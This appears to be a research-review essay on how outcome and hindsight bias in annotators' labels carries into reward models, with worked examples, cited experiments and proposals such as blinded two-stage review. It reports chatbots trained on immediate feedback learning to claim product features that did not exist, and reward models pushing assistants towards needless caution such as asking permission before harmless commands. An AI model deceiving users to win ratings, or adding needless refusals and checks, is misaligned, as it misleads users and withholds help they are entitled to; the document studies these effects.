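If annotators mark decisions down for turning out badly, a reward model trained on their labels will learn some version of that penalty. Its size depends on who knew the outcome and which cases the annotators labelled. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training a reward model on critiques from writers who were randomly told different outcomes. One of the closest studies, *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), trained models on preferences and the one or two sentences people wrote to explain them, but it compared training methods, not what the annotators knew. Other experiments address parts of the question, and in some of them knowing the outcome improved the training.

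### A label with a penalty in it

Write q for the ex ante quality of a decision on the annotators' scale, and let o be 1 after a bad outcome and 0 after a good one. The simplest biased label is

label = q − b × o + noise

where b is the number of points that a bad outcome costs. A dataset that stores only the label doesn't show whether the annotator knew o. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, propose treating all feedback as dependent on a "feedback state", which includes what the person knew at the time.

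Training on squared error pushes a reward model towards the average label for whatever it can see. If it sees the decision but not the outcome, it learns

r = q − b × p

where p is the share of bad outcomes among the labelled cases of that kind. More labels average out the noise but leave the penalty in place.

The penalty counts risk twice if q already includes it. Suppose that a decision's benefits are worth v points, harm should cost c points, and harm follows at a true rate h, so that q = v − c × h. If the annotators label a representative sample, p equals h and the reward model learns

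r = v − (c + b) × h

The penalty for risk is now c + b instead of c. This is an error only if the annotators had already allowed for the risk. If they had ignored it, a penalty of exactly c would correct the omission. Part of b can also reflect a fair inference from the outcome when the file leaves out something the decision maker knew.

| Who sees the outcome | Score the reward model learns |
|---|---|
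| Annotator and reward model | q after a good outcome, q − b after a bad one |
| Annotator only | q − b × p, whatever happens this time |
| Neither | q |

When a transcript includes the outcome, such as a failed test at the end, the annotators and the reward model both have access to it. The reward model then gives the same decision a lower score when the outcome is unlucky. Over many attempts, the average penalty is b, the penalty for a harmful outcome, times the true rate of harm, even if the annotators saw too many failures. Developers could in principle recover q, the quality of the decision apart from its outcome, by giving every transcript the same ending before scoring it.

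When the annotator sees the outcome but the reward model doesn't, the model has to predict it from the decision. It therefore gives a lower score to any kind of decision that often went wrong in the labelled cases, even when a particular decision of that kind turns out well. The last row of the table assumes that annotators can't infer the outcome, for instance from the fact that someone sent the case for review.

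Marks on individual errors work the same way. In the earlier example of selective noticing, reviewers marked a real omission in 80% of failures and 40% of successes. A process reward model that isn't given the outcome would give the omission a 43% chance of being an error if 8% of the labelled cases ended badly, and a 60% chance if half of them did.

### A worked example

Suppose b is 1, which is close to the gap among the Dutch supervisors who scored trainees out of 10. Option A has a quality of 6.3 and causes harm 8% of the time. Option B has a quality of 6.0 and never causes harm. A's quality of 6.3 already includes the risk of harm, so A is the better choice.

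Out of 1,000 uses of A, 80 end in harm. If the annotators label all 1,000, A's average falls to 6.22, which is still higher than B's. But reviews tend to concentrate on bad outcomes. If the annotators label all 80 harmful cases and only 80 of the 920 harmless ones, half of the labelled A cases ended badly, and A's average falls to 5.8, which is lower than B's.

In general, the better option loses when

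b × (p_A − p_B) > q_A − q_B

With b = 1, the ranking reverses once more than 30% of the labelled A cases ended badly. If every case were labelled, b would have to exceed 3.75 points. A one-point bias therefore reverses the ranking only when the selection is skewed, and skewed selection has no effect without the bias, because unbiased annotators would give A an average of 6.3 whichever cases they saw. Replacing the penalty for failure with an equal bonus for success would raise both options' averages by the same amount, so the ranking would not change.

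Many reward models learn from preferences instead of scores. The formula given earlier for the probability that a reviewer prefers one piece of work to another is the Bradley-Terry model. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

| Labels | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of preferring A |
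|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome bias | 6.30 | 6.00 | 0.574 |
| Bias, all cases labelled | 6.22 | 6.00 | 0.555 |
| Bias, half of labelled A cases ended badly | 5.80 | 6.00 | 0.450 |

These figures depend on an arbitrary choice to count one rating point as one unit on the model's scale. They come from applying the formula to average scores. Applying it to good and bad outcomes separately and then averaging the results gives almost the same figures for the biased labels, 0.555 and 0.453.

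The next stage of training can amplify a change from 57% to 45%. Developers commonly train a model to maximise its reward score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its starting behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of choosing A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β), where r is the reward score. If the model starts by choosing each option half the time and β is 0.1, it would choose A 95% of the time after training on unbiased labels and 90% after training on biased labels for all cases. With the skewed selection, it would choose A only 12% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so these numbers illustrate the direction of the effect and are not a forecast.

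### Which behaviour would score well

In the example, training rewards the defensive choice. A medical assistant might learn to recommend a scan for everyone, or a coding assistant to ask permission before every harmless command.

This prediction holds only if B's downsides, such as delay, expense or a false alarm, are invisible to the annotators or too minor for them to mark down. If a needless scan led to a needless operation and the annotators heard about it, they would mark B down too. The reward model must also be able to identify the risky option from its input. Finally, the risk must differ between possible answers to the same task. If a task usually ends badly whatever the model does, every answer's score falls by about the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

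Under other conditions the penalty would discourage caution. Superiors gave auditors lower ratings when a justified investigation found nothing, and such labels would teach a model to stop investigating. Caution can also look harmful because people reserve it for difficult cases. If careful doctors order a certain test mainly for very sick patients, and the reward model can't detect how sick the patients were, it will associate the test with deaths. Training therefore steers a model away from whatever tended to precede bad outcomes in the labelled cases, whether that was a risk worth taking, a real mistake or a sensible precaution.

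### Step labels computed from results

Some developers deliberately build the outcome into their labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, wanted a process reward model for mathematics without paying people to check every line. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and measured it like this:

1. Take a solution up to a given step.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish it N times.
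3. Compare the N final answers with the known correct one.
4. Give the step a soft label equal to the share of right answers, or a hard label of 1 if at least one was right and 0 if none was.

When N, the number of completions per step, was 4, the hard labels agreed with human judgment on 86% of 160 hand-checked steps from school-level problems. Accuracy fell when N was larger, because a completer can recover from a mistake, and a wrong step gets a label of 1 if at least one completion succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step will be mislabeled 34% of the time with 4 completions and 57% of the time with 8.

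The labels were still useful for training. Training with them raised the score of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the school-level problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. Training with a reward model that judged only whole solutions raised the scores to 81.8% and 31.3%.

Averaging over several completions keeps one lucky guess from deciding the label, but it removes only the luck in the completer's own choices. In the earlier museum example, an agent sensibly opened the museum's website, which was out of date. Rerunning the agent from that step would always produce the wrong closing time, so the sensible step would get a label of 0. To estimate the step's true 90% success rate, the developers would have to average over many museums.

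In mathematics too, a label based on results can be wrong about a step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same kind of reward model on labels from different sources. They tested how well each model found errors in ProcessBench, the set of expert-marked solutions mentioned earlier. They also had each model pick the best of eight solutions and counted how often its choice had the right answer.

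| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Right answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

(F1 here combines accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, and it is low if either is low.)

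The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the smallest set of labels. The ranking nearly reversed when the models were used to pick solutions with the right answer, although the differences were small. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than using any of these reward models. A developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen the labels based on results and ended up with a model that was worse at judging reasoning.

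The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison, because the Qwen team used the same solutions for both and changed only the labelling method. On a set of Olympiad problems, the model trained on completions classified only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions as correct, against 97.1% for the model trained on a language model's judgments. A likely reason is that the completer often fails on hard problems even after a sound step, so sound steps get labelled as errors. Judging doctors by their patients' outcomes similarly penalises careful doctors who treat the sickest patients.

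Outcome-based labels also miss errors that don't change the final answer. The test set included 521 solutions with a mistake in the reasoning but a correct final answer. Based on the reported percentages, a reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the mistake in about 19 of them, while one trained on the human labels found about 174. The two sets of labels cover different solutions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect such a gap if the first model had learned to treat a step as correct whenever the final answer is correct.

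The Qwen team got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and the language model agreed on where the error was. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, worked roughly as well for finding errors as training on the language model's labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also reports that automatic step labels can be less accurate than human or model judgments and that this kind of filtering helps. The ranking of human over model labels may already be out of date. The model labels came from an ordinary 2024 model, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 on the same error-finding test without any special training.

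### When showing the outcome improves the labels

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, got better training feedback by revealing outcomes to annotators, although the human evidence suggests hiding them. In their main setting, a customer is shopping for a product that meets a specific need, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot has a table of features and prices that the customer can't fully see. The customer asks it questions, decides whether to buy, and gives feedback.

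In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the customer gives feedback after finding out whether the purchase has the required feature, rather than straight after the conversation as in ordinary training. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In a check on ten scenarios, its choices always matched those of the majority of 30 people.

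Chatbots trained on immediate feedback learned to claim features the products didn't have. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before learning the result (1–5) | Rating afterwards | True utility | Purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated results | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

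True utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The customers were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought.

*RLHS* also contains a theorem about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose an evaluator compares two courses of events after watching N steps of each. Rewards at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. Let D be the true difference in total reward and k a measure of how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the probability of preferring the first lies between

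σ(k(D − ε)) and σ(k(D + ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error ε is 9 for an evaluator who sees no further steps, 1.1 for one who sees 20 and 0.05 for one who sees 50. Looking far enough ahead therefore brings the evaluator's preference as close as desired to that of someone who sees everything. But the theorem assumes that the evaluator cares only about the total reward in what happened. It covers how accurately results are measured, not whether a decision was sound given what the decision maker knew.

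This difference explains most of the apparent conflict with the experiments on people. The chatbot knew that the television lacked 8K resolution and the customer did not, so the result exposed a false statement that was already bad advice when the chatbot made it. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the outcome revealed actor information. The physicians in the bypass case had no such private information, so the patient's death revealed nothing about their reasoning.

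The result also replaced the evaluator's own forecast, which the chatbot had corrupted. In the notation above, an evaluator who judges only by results gives a label of v − c × o, which averages v − c × h and so counts the risk once. Outcome bias arises when an evaluator who has already allowed for the risk deducts more points for the bad result. *RLHS* also simulated results as part of every interaction, rather than selecting failures for review.

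The same reasoning supports *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains models to forecast events using only information from before the forecast, then rewards them based on what happened. Since the task is to predict the event, its outcome is the right thing to score against, provided there are enough forecasts for luck to average out.

Preferences based on results can train a reward model to favour options that risk rare disasters. For example, an option that gains 1 point 99% of the time and loses 200 points otherwise loses about 1 point on average, while doing nothing always scores 0. If evaluators see one result at a time and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they will prefer the gamble in about 72% of comparisons, because it usually pays off. A reward model trained on these preferences would favour the gamble, which is the opposite of a defensive choice. The shopping experiments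 had no such extreme losses, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

In one failure case, a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on simulated results mentioned only a suitable $950 model and left out another at $770. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but not what the alternatives were, so this feedback gave the chatbot little incentive to mention the cheaper model.

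### Teachers and critics that know the answer

Much recent work on language models gives a critic or teacher information during training that the model being trained, the student, does not see. This privileged information is usually the correct solution to a problem, so the critic or teacher is partly comparable to an annotator who knows how a case ended.

The closest match to the algebra above comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's choice of each next word (or part of a word). *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student that can't see the teacher's extra information does best by matching the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything that information might have been. This matches the result for a reward model when only the annotators know the outcome, with word choices in place of scores.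 The extra information gave the teacher a large advantage that the student can't copy. Starting from failed attempts, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%.

Informed teachers can also pass on confidence that the student has no basis for. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 100 mathematics problems with and without seeing a correct solution. Its responses contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" when it couldn't see the solution, and 8.8 when it could. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses, written either with the solution or without it.

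| Training text | Accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.2% | 54.8% |
| Written without the solution | 90.9% | 51.0% |
| Written with the solution in view | 65.5% | 20.2% |

Every training response reached the right answer, so verifying the answers would not have revealed the problem. The student learned to skip the doubting and checking it still needed. A critic who knows the outcome might write equally confident critiques, but the human evidence is less worrying because the Dutch supervisors softened about half of their criticism whether or not the patient recovered.

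*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on how the information given to a teacher affects its students, and tentatively ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to reveal. In one comparison, students scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when it had no extra information, and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. In another, a critique that corrected only the faulty steps beat a full reference solution by 5.27 points. If this carries over to annotation, telling a reviewer only that a case failed would help least, and showing where a step went wrong would be better.

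Other results show that extra information does not always make a teacher model better. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) found that showing the solution to a teacher already stronger than its student lowered the student's accuracy compared with ordinary distillation. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), models used the solution to choose between ways of continuing a flawed attempt. This raised success by 5.7 points for the smallest model but had no reliable effect for the two larger ones. *DOPD* (2026) gave the extra information to the teacher, the student or both. Giving it to only one of them helped slightly early in training but did harm later, and the apparent advantage disappeared when both had it.

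Sometimes the extra information clearly helps. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents for customer service and online shopping on critiques of the agents' mistakes. The critic, a larger model, could see the correct actions and the grading criteria. Training on both critiques and corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 percentage points. When the customer-service critic could not see the correct actions and criteria, the agents' success rate fell by an average of 7.5 points.

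The critics had different instructions for handling hindsight. The shopping critic had to justify its criticism from what the agent could see on the screen. The customer-service critic had to report a misstep only if it affected the outcome, and to pass a "harmless, recoverable, or cosmetic variation". The same slip could therefore count as an error in one conversation but not in another, as in ReCast-2K. Zeng and colleagues tested this rule only together with the rest of the critic's detailed instructions. When they replaced those instructions with bare questions, such as whether the step was a mistake, but still let the critic see the correct actions, success fell by 6.5 points for one agent and 2.1 for another, and barely changed for the third. They didn't run this test on the shopping critic.

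A reference answer can also improve judgments of the reasoning itself. In *Gained in Translation* (2026), judges with a reference response were better at recognising correct reasoning, even when it led to a wrong final answer, whereas outcome bias would have made them more likely to mark that reasoning as wrong.

In reinforcement learning, "critic" also means a model that predicts the final reward partway through an attempt. Developers use its predictions to judge which parts of the attempt helped. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gave such a critic the reference answer and points out that this leaves the ideal prediction unchanged, because the problem already determines the answer. Training rewards rose faster, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a critic with extra information explained 97% of the variation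 in rewards by the end of a response, compared with 53% for a critic without it. Still, the models trained with the two critics differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

The argument that the ideal prediction stays the same fails when the outcome depends partly on luck. A mathematics problem has one answer, but the same operation on the same patient can end in recovery or death. A critic given the death in advance would predict the same low reward at every step, however good the decisions were. Most of the 2026 experiments use problems with a fixed answer or a checkable correct action, so they show the effect of giving a teacher more information than its student, but not the effect of telling a judge the result of a decision that depended partly on luck.

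## Ways to keep the outcome out of the judgment, and how well they work

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome, but this does little. It made no significant difference when Fischhoff tried it. His students were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had changed how they read the passage he gave them, so they could hardly correct for it. Other remedies give reviewers a specific task or temporarily withhold the outcome.

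### Warnings and instructions

Hugh and Dekker conclude from several experiments with simulated cases that urging people to avoid hindsight bias doesn't work on its own. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* also calls such warnings ineffective.

The wording of an instruction can affect how well it works. Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, tested several instructions on people evaluating an auditor accused of negligence. A simple warning about the influence of outcomes had only a weak effect. Two stronger instructions reduced the outcome effect significantly. One stressed that letting the outcome influence the judgment is an error of reasoning, and the other stressed how serious the evaluation was. Hugh and Dekker describe a version of the second, in which mock jurors had to consider what their verdict would do to the defendant's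 career and personal life.

An instruction like that could simply make people more lenient. A researcher could check by also giving it to jurors who don't know the outcome. If it raises their ratings of the auditor as much as it raises the ratings from jurors who do know, it has made jurors more lenient without reducing outcome bias. Any instruction to rely less on outcomes also has the drawback Grenier and colleagues identified, which is that it increases error in cases where the auditor probably was at fault.

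An explanation of why the outcome shouldn't count would be easy to add to the guidelines for people who annotate AI transcripts, though an appeal to the defendant's career would not. The explanation should probably come before the transcript, because knowing the outcome seems to bias people partly by changing how they interpret the evidence, and a later warning would have to undo that interpretation. Nobody has tested either point on annotators.

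### Considering other outcomes

People who learn how something ended think of the causes that led there, so considering a different ending should make them think of its causes too. In Lowe and Reckers's experiment, jurors who considered how a bankrupt company might have survived judged the auditor's report more favorably. Hugh and Dekker similarly suggest that medical experts in misdiagnosis cases could list the other possible diagnoses and give a reason why each might have been correct.

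Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that the method has limits. They cite three earlier studies, including one by Arkes and colleagues from 1988, in which the method weakened hindsight bias without eliminating it. They suspected that trying too hard could make the bias worse, and tested this with Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas. In one experiment, 79 students estimated the probability of a victory. Most already knew who had won, and some of these students listed ways the other side could have won before making their estimates.

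| What the students knew and did | Estimated probability of the winner |
|---|---|
| Learned no outcome | 48.3% |
| Learned the outcome, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Learned the outcome, had to list two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Learned the outcome, had to list ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Asking students to list ten alternatives raised the bias from about 10 points to 20. They found this hard, managing fewer than nine on average, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the losing side never had much of a chance. In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve again increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

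It is unclear whether listing two alternatives reduces hindsight bias. Sanna and colleagues found no significant bias in students who listed two, but their estimates were not significantly lower than those of students who listed none. The difference was 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 13. In the other experiment, with 56 students, those who listed two alternatives put the winner's chances 10.5 points higher than students who didn't know the outcome. This difference is as large as Fischhoff's original effect and missed significance only because the groups were so small. It therefore seems sensible to ask a reviewer for one or two alternatives and never for a long list, but the benefit may be slight.

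In a related method, reviewers take the outcome as given and consider what else could have caused it. Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed the research and concluded that this can reduce hindsight bias. The method would suit failure attribution, where annotators could be required to name one possible cause other than the agent's mistake, such as an out-of-date website. Roese and Vohs also warn that new tools for visualising data may increase the bias. A display that opens a failed run at the step where it broke down might have this effect.

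Drawing professional judges' attention to other people with an interest in the decision may work better than asking them to consider other outcomes. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, tested two methods on 157 American state judges. Knowing about a bad outcome made the judges rate the auditors lower, but one of the methods brought the ratings back to about the level given by judges who knew no outcome. That method probably wasn't considering other outcomes, because Hugh and Dekker cite this experiment as a sign that judges benefit less from doing so than juries do. An Indonesian article, *Strategi mitigasi bias hindsight evaluator dalam keputusan auditor independen* (2010), credits Anderson and colleagues with a method that draws attention to "alternative stakeholders". In an audit, these might include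 employees who would lose their jobs if a needless warning scared off the company's lenders.

### Explanations and predictions in the file

Another approach is to add a better defence of the decision to the file. This failed when Brazel's group tried it with auditors who had investigated justified suspicions and found nothing. A note in the file explained why the work went over budget, but the auditors' superiors still knew the outcome.

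Recording the odds in advance might work better. *Hindsight Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that instructing a jury doesn't help and that people have to write down their predictions beforehand. An AI agent could log how reliable it expects a source to be before opening it, so that a reviewer wouldn't have to guess the risk after a failure. At best, this would prevent only hindsight bias, because people in the roulette experiment showed outcome bias even though they knew the exact odds. The agent's estimate could also be wrong, in which case the reviewer would have to judge that too.

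### Blinding human reviewers

Blinding can remove the influence of the outcome entirely if reviewers can't guess it, but they often can. A radiologist who receives X-rays from a lawyer knows that somebody has complained. Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist who always asks himself "what was missed on these films?" They think the only way to recreate the original conditions is to mix the films into a stack of routine work without telling the reviewer. A pathologist has proposed a similar method for disputed cervical smears, which reviewers would read among many normal and abnormal slides without being told of the lawsuit. Hugh and Dekker call the idea utopian and say it is almost never done for Australian court cases.

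Breast screening programmes fairly often hide the outcome when they review past images, because they want to know how many cancers their radiologists missed. An interval cancer is one that appears after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some programmes slip the earlier images of women with interval cancers into the radiologists' daily workload, but more often they mix them with normal images in a special review (Houssami and Hunter, 2017, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*). In a "semi-informed" review, the radiologists know that every woman developed cancer but not where in the breast it was.

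In the Norwegian study *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed images from 231 women with interval cancers. For the blinded reviews, the researchers mixed these with other images.

| Type of review | Interval cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Blinded, one radiologist | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, pairs | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, one radiologist | 83 (35.9%) |
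| Informed, consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

Informed radiologists working alone classed 80% more cancers as missed than blinded ones did. Reaching a consensus barely reduced the figure, so in this case group discussion did much less than blinding to correct for hindsight.

The blinded figures may still be too high. Nearly half of the sets of images in the study (348 of 721) came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening the share is below 1%, so a radiologist who knows about the review has good reason to be more suspicious than usual. The threshold for calling a cancer missed mattered even more than blinding. Thirty-nine cancers counted as missed when at least four radiologists had to give a score of "probably benign" or worse, but only three did when the score had to be "probably malignant" or worse.

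Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, used blinding and then disclosure. Five outside radiologists first read 239 screening examinations without knowing which women had later developed cancer. They then met to discuss the 110 women who had developed it, using the later images and laboratory findings. They didn't re-examine the 53 examinations in which none of the five had seen anything suspicious. Of the other 57, they classed 18 as missed cancers.

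This rule limits hindsight bias, because nobody can call a tumour obvious after five experts have failed to see it. It also prevents the second stage from finding anything that all five missed.

The healthy women in the first stage were an essential comparison group. At least two radiologists had marked something suspicious in 41 of the 110 examinations that preceded a cancer (37%), and in 43 of the 90 examinations from women whose next screening was normal (48%). The comparison may not be exact, since in the women with cancer the mark was supposed to be at the site of the tumour. Still, a review of the cancer cases alone would have made these marks look like much stronger evidence of missed warnings than they were. A review of only failed AI runs has the same problem, because it includes no successful runs for comparison.

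Staged disclosure is now routine in research on screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each woman's screening images before the images that revealed the cancer, expressly to limit hindsight bias. In *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, Dutch reviewers also started without the later images. Neither study tested the procedure against another, so they add no evidence on how well it works. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner documents a trace from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample.

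### Blinding a language model

Language models are easier to blind than people because a fresh session has no memory of the previous one. Christian and Mazor (2026) used this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* to compare telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. They studied race, gender and the user's identity, not outcomes, but reviewers who know an outcome face the same problem of answering as if they didn't know it.

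Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both well behind current models. They asked each model 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, giving 520 versions, and wrote one version of each question that mentioned neither. They then measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer to the version without race or gender. They measured this gap in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes, so a gap of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.72.

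| Instruction | Average gap, Qwen | Average gap, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them, after seeing the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions did reduce the average advantage of some groups over others, so a developer who checked only the averages would have thought they were working. Individual answers became less like what the model would have said without the information, partly because the models became more inclined to say yes. (A large gap in logits doesn't always change the decision, since a model can go from very sure to extremely sure.)

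Christian and Mazor then let the models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen did so 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. They usually removed the person's race but often left in words such as "he" or "she". Christian and Mazor therefore redacted the questions properly and gave the models the copy's answers. Both models mostly adopted these answers. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than under any instruction, and the significant differences between groups disappeared.

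This worked less well when the model had a side to favour. In another test, the models judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else, and the copy wasn't told which party was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. When a model reviews transcripts, it is therefore safer to record the blinded copy's verdict as final than to let a copy that has been told the outcome overrule it.

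The recent models in Jhang's experiment were better at setting an outcome aside, and if anything overcorrected slightly. A developer who can withhold the outcome doesn't need to rely on this ability, but redacting it is the hard part. Removing "she" from a loan application is simple compared with removing the outcome from a medical summary, where the choice of symptoms can give away the diagnosis.

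### The case against full blinding

A bad outcome can expose an error that nobody would have looked for. Suppose two drugs come in nearly identical bottles and a nurse picks up the wrong one, but the chart lists the right one. A reviewer who reads the chart will find nothing wrong. Someone checks the bottle only because the patient reacts to the drug. Similarly, customers in the shopping experiments on chatbots couldn't tell that the chatbot had made something up until they saw the product. The radiologists who knew where a tumour would appear found more real nodules as well as more imaginary ones.

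Blinding also discards evidence when the file is incomplete, because harm is then a fair reason to think somewhat worse of the decision.

Van Sassen and colleagues argue that withholding the outcome would deprive trainees of useful criticism and isn't feasible in daily practice. The second objection is serious, because the supervisor often knows the patient or has to deal with the complication. The researchers recommend separating the score from the written feedback and giving more weight to the feedback. This protects the trainee from an unfair score, but on its own it doesn't remove the outcome's influence on either the score or the comments.

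These objections concern what reviewers lose if they never learn the outcome, or learn it too late to help a trainee. They are weaker when the outcome is withheld only briefly, especially if the reviewer is an annotator who has never met the patient.

### A two-stage review

A reviewer could score and criticise the decision before learning the outcome, then add anything the outcome reveals as separate comments. Evidence supports parts of this procedure, but nobody seems to have tested the whole.

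| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Cut the file off at the decision, and mix in cases that ended well | Tested in breast screening; a proposal for AI transcripts |
| 2. Mark the errors, write the critique and give the score | Blinding changed verdicts on mammograms; its effect on written critiques is untested |
| 3. Lock this first record, then reveal the outcome | Researchers use this order in screening reviews, but have not shown what locking adds |
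| 4. Record any further errors in a separate field | Proposal |
| 5. Note whether each one was knowable at the time | Proposal, and likely to suffer from hindsight bias |
| 6. Check those notes against other blinded reviews | Proposal, similar to the rule used by Moshina and colleagues |

Step 5 is the weakest because it relies on reviewers to estimate what they could have known without the outcome, which Fischhoff's students overestimated. A reviewer who has just learned about a blood clot will tend to write that anyone could have suspected one. Requiring reviewers to cite the line in the file that contained the warning would help a little. It would rule out facts that appeared only later, but reviewers could still mistake a vague early sign for an obvious one.

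Step 6 is a better safeguard. Several people review the same file without knowing the outcome, and a point added later counts as knowable only if at least one of them had raised it independently. This will miss some real errors. If each blinded reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, the chance that at least one of five will notice it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The remaining third of such flaws would be recorded as "not shown to be knowable", which is more accurate than "not knowable".

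The first record should be used to train a reward model if the aim is to grade decisions. The second is useful for repairing the system, for instance by showing a developer that a website is out of date even though the agent was right to trust it. An addition that passes step 6 could join the first record, but only if cases that ended well get the same check. Otherwise selective noticing would return, because only the failures would receive extra criticisms.

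Cutting off a long agent transcript before the final answer doesn't hide how the earlier choices turned out, because the result of each step usually appears in the next one. The reviewer would have to judge each step before reading further. That is slow for a run of 130 steps, but pausing to judge only a few important choices may be enough.

The extra work is considerable. If Who&When had as many successful runs as failed ones, its experts would have needed roughly twice the 84 hours they spent, not counting the second stage. Developers can skip this work when the outcome can't mislead the person labeling, as with labels on final answers or lines of algebra.

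### Measuring the bias in one's own annotators

Before introducing blinding, a developer can run a vignette experiment to measure how much the outcome affects its annotators. Each annotator is randomly assigned to read either the good or the bad ending. Researchers have tested this design thoroughly on physicians and auditors, but using it as a routine check on people who annotate AI transcripts is only a proposal.

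The number of ratings needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For a difference of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, this gives

n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.25 ≈ 141

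or 282 ratings in all. Detecting a full point, the size of the gap among the Dutch supervisors, would take only about 35 per group, and detecting a quarter of a point about 564. A third group that learns no outcome would show whether failure lowers the ratings or success raises them, at the cost of another 141.

The formula assumes independent ratings, which in the simplest case means 282 different people. Few projects have that many annotators, but each person can rate several cases, some with good endings and some with bad ones, as long as nobody sees both versions of the same case. An annotator's harshness then affects both groups and cancels out in the comparison. Van Sassen and colleagues used this design, and calculated beforehand that they needed 52 supervisors to detect a medium-sized effect. Judging from their published results, the gap between a supervisor's average scores for good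 and bad endings had a standard deviation of about 1.24 points. With that much variation, about 50 people rating six cases each could detect a difference of half a point, using nearly the same total number of ratings (300). A team of three annotators could measure its own bias this way, but not the bias of annotators in general.

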